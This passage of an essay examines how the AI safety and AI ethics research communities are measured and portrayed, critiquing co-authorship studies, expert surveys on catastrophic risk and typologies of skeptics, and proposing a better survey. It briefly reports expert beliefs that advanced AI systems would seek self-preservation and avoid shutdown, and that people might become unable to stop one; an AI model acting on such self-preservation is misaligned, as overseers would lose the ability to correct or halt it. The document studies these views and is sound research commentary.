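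The papers that Luna classified as disengaged are the other weak point. The hand check covered all 172 papers that the model first placed in one of the three rarer groups, but only 100 of the rest. Even if a random sample of 100 papers contained no errors, the error rate could still be 3%. If 3% of the roughly 3,370 disengaged papers were engaged, there would be about 100 more engaged papers than the 163 counted.

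Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that dividing the papers into two fields is a simplification, and that they left out social media and the forums where much of the safety debate happens. No independent reader checked Sol's work. The two authors openly favor bridging the fields, but allow that confrontation or separation may sometimes be better.

### Why half of the regular authors count as mixed

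Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics. A language model then discarded papers that used a term but were about something else, leaving 6,442.

One paper reported that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field and called this a "schism". But in the same data, 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers are "mixed", 27% are purely safety authors and 22% are purely ethics authors.

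Both figures come from the way Roytburg and Miller labeled papers and authors. They divided the number of safety terms in a paper by the number of terms from either list. A paper that scores 1 counts as safety, 0 as ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They then combined each author's papers in the same way, so a single term from the other list is enough to make an author mixed. Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, but five papers picked at random have a 39% chance of including at least one. An author with one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper also counts as mixed.

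The 83.1% seems to come from a calculation with only two categories. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. Both percentages hold if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 are between the two. That puts 83 within one field and leaves no room for a third category, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one of the two fields. Either way, the 83% does not describe a mixed group that makes up half of the regular authors.

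The labels also depend on vocabulary, because they came from counting words. The safety list includes "validation" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "misinformation" and "transparency". A fairness researcher who validates a hiring tool could therefore be labeled a mixed author without having thought about loss of control. The language model agreed closely with human readers about which papers to keep, but that agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

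In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data, the ethics side looks like a loose collection of small groups rather than a single camp. They measured how often a chain of co-authors connects two people in five steps or fewer. It did so for 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Ethics authors were therefore slightly easier to connect with safety authors than with each other. The two fields are still somewhat separate, since 21.5% of the mixed pairs would have been connected if the labels had been assigned at random.

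### What AI experts tell surveys

Existing surveys have mostly asked AI researchers in general about their beliefs. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimated chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a fellowship program in Cambridge that also funded the study.

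Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tend to agree that advanced systems will try to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

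These are clusters of statements, and many people do not fit neatly into either. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute would also be hard to place, since she says AI only does what people tell it to do and also warns that it could help kill large numbers of people.

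The survey had no category for ethics researchers. Participants could describe themselves as academic researchers, industry engineers or researchers, or safety researchers, so a fairness researcher at a university would have counted as an academic. None of the nine statements mentions bias, wages or corporate power. The survey is also weak evidence about safety researchers. Their average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered.

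Field thinks some skepticism may come from not knowing the research. 63% of participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. People who find the idea implausible may also be less inclined to read about it. When Field had participants read a short passage about AI risk, their opinions barely changed.

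One survey participant wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This is nearly Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulating harms, and it is closer to the critics' views than any of the survey's nine statements.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a much larger survey from the summer of 2024, in which 4,260 people who had published AI papers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, a result that critics could easily quote too confidently. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks.

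But the question asks for one worry, so it measures priorities. Only 4.5% of the AI researchers named bias, which doesn't mean the rest think bias is unreal. A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead, and according to Field roughly 40% of its participants gave a chance above 10% that AI would have catastrophic results. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. That person would accept claim 1, that present harms come first, and deny claim 4.

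O'Donovan and colleagues found that among researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who don't, 1% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10% about hype. This is some evidence that claims 3 and 4 are linked, though most people in both groups named a different top worry.

The survey drew on papers in four AI categories of a preprint archive. Its participants included social scientists who study AI, but it did not report ethics researchers' answers separately. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell had criticized the AI Impacts survey for a similar gap, because it recruited from leading AI conferences but not from FAccT or AIES.

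### Portraits by outsiders

Without a survey of the critics, commentators have described them from impressions. A 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security sorts people in the AI debate into three factions. "Doomsayers" worry about extinction, "warriors" talk about national security and competition, and the critics are "reformers", who concentrate on the present and push back against the doomsayers.

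In their essay, Schneier and Sanders write favorably about the reformers and name seven, including Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, but no union official or civil-rights lawyer. They observe that many of the group's leaders are women, people of color or LGBTQ, but acknowledge that they don't have a census. By comparison, Roytburg and Miller found 7,264 authors whose papers used only ethics terms.

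A less friendly portrait comes from Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, describes six types of skeptic:

- people who are not experts
- experts in the wrong branch of AI
- professional skeptics, who question everything
- people who haven't read the literature
- people who know only weak versions of the arguments
- people with a conflict of interest or a bias

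None of these types describes someone who knows the strongest arguments, has nothing to gain and still disagrees. Yampolskiy calls skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings", but each type explains why someone is mistaken, so the typology has no place for a skeptic who has a good point.

Yampolskiy also lists more than 30 objections to worrying about AI risk. They include versions of claim 1 ("Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety") and claim 4 ("We can Always just Turn it Off"). The list has no entry for claim 2, that the root cause is power, or for claims 6 and 7, about who benefits from extinction talk and where its ideas came from. Field drew the nine survey statements from interviews with AI experts, then used this list to sort them. So it is not surprising that the survey found disagreement about whether machines are controllable but nothing about who has power over them.

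Yampolskiy reserves the word "denier" for people who reject even the risks of systems already in use. Most fairness researchers do not fit that definition, because they document those risks.

Bristow and colleagues collected several attempts to sort opinion about AI into more than two camps, and concluded that nobody had yet mapped it comprehensively. They list nine issues on which people disagree, such as whether intelligence is measurable, whether concentrated power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether openly published models are dangerous. Treated as yes-or-no questions, these issues allow 512 combinations of answers. Many of these combinations probably have no adherents, but a map based on impressions can't show which ones, or how many people hold the rest.

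### How a few voices come to stand for thousands

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures, 47 ethics papers discuss AI safety, and 26 of them reject its framing. About 1,700 other ethics papers, on subjects such as hiring tools or medical software, don't discuss it. A safety researcher who searched only for ethics papers about safety would miss these and reasonably conclude that most of the field is hostile.

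News coverage probably exaggerates this further. A reporter who needs a reply to an extinction warning will call someone who has already replied to one, such as Bender or Gebru, rather than the author of a paper on loan decisions. Each interview makes the next one more likely. These critics may be right, and may have thought about the question more than their colleagues. But the field didn't choose them as its representatives, and they don't always claim to speak for it.

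People inside a field can also misjudge what their colleagues believe. Bristow and colleagues warn of "pluralistic ignorance", in which people keep quiet because each thinks nobody else in the community shares their doubts. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), researchers asked experts how likely it is that digital minds, computer systems with experiences of their own, will exist by 2040. They also asked each expert to guess their own group's median answer. AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but their median was 50%. Forecasters overestimated theirs, guessing about 30% when it was 15%. If experts can misjudge their own colleagues by 15 points or more, outsiders' impressions of what the critics believe deserve little confidence.

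### Why silence doesn't show belief

"Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss loss of control. Bender and Mitchell, who co-wrote it, have since taken very different positions on the subject, so any single view attributed to both because of the omission would be wrong for at least one of them.

Safety papers also leave topics out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 60% of them never mention AI ethics, but it would be unfair to conclude that the researchers who wrote them don't believe discrimination exists. Most papers address one question, and reviewers rarely reward researchers for giving opinions on another.

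Researchers can also agree with claim 2 without saying so in their papers. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the papers that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 69% addressed fairness, mostly as unequal outcomes between groups. The work on accountability mainly proposed auditing tools and industry standards, and included little on regulation. When Laufer and colleagues asked people connected with the conference what it was missing, some wanted it to examine the role of power and capitalism, a concern that readers might not have guessed from the papers.

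### A survey of the critics

No published survey appears to have asked each group of critics about the seven claims. The closest is a questionnaire that Laufer and colleagues emailed to 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organizers, 60 of whom replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal", none chose "conservative" or "libertarian", and the most common answer among the rest was "socialist". The main open questions were about the conference's values, its faults and its effect on the world, not about catastrophic risk. The replies show a political leaning, but that does not establish any position on AI safety.

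A better survey would avoid asking people whether they "agree with the critics", or whether they care about "safety" or "ethics", since both words mean different things to different people. It could test each claim with a more specific question:

| Claim | A question that would test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Present harms come first | How would you divide $100 million among work on discrimination, jobs, fraud and loss of control? |
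| 2. The root cause is power | If a public agency owned the same system, how much of the harm would remain? |
| 3. AI's abilities are oversold | Which of these ten tasks can current systems do as well as a trained person? |
| 4. Loss of control is not a realistic danger | How likely is it that, by 2050, people will be unable to stop an AI system that is causing mass deaths? |
| 5. Extinction talk distracts | Can you name a grant, a hearing or a job that your field lost because of it? |
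| 6. That talk serves AI companies | Do the warnings help the companies? Do executives give them for that reason? |
| 7. The ideas behind AI safety discredit it | Would the argument about loss of control be stronger if it came from someone with no link to longtermism? |

Claim 6 needs two questions because a person can accept its mild version and reject its strong one. The question about claim 4 should allow "I have no view" and "nobody can estimate this" as answers. Otherwise, a lawyer who has never thought about superintelligence would have to choose a number, and the survey would report that number as a belief.

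The survey should then ask everyone to guess how their own group and the other groups answered. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers who work on language software, used this method because a few dominant voices or social media might have misled researchers about what others in their field believed. Safety researchers and journalists should guess too. Suppose they think 80% of fairness researchers consider loss of control impossible, fairness researchers themselves guess 60%, and the real figure is 30%. Outsiders would then be wrong by 50 points and insiders by 30, and these errors would measure how far the beliefs attributed to fairness researchers differ from the ones they hold.

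Surveys should let participants choose more than one group, since a union official can also accept part of the case for catastrophic risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, let them list several areas of expertise. Lack of transparency was chosen by 163 experts and AI that pursues its own goals by 125, so at least 16 chose both.

The main difficulty with such a survey would be getting enough replies. With 60 replies, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, even if the people who reply are typical. Splitting those replies evenly among five groups would leave 12 per group and a margin of 28 points. A margin of 10 points would take roughly 100 replies per group. At the 6.5% response rate that Laufer and colleagues got, the organizers would need to invite more than 7,000 people across the five groups, and there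 may not be enough civil-rights lawyers who work on AI to make up their share.

Some critics would also refuse to answer because they think estimating the chance of extinction already treats it as a serious possibility. The organizers should ask for their reasons and report them separately from people who never opened the email.
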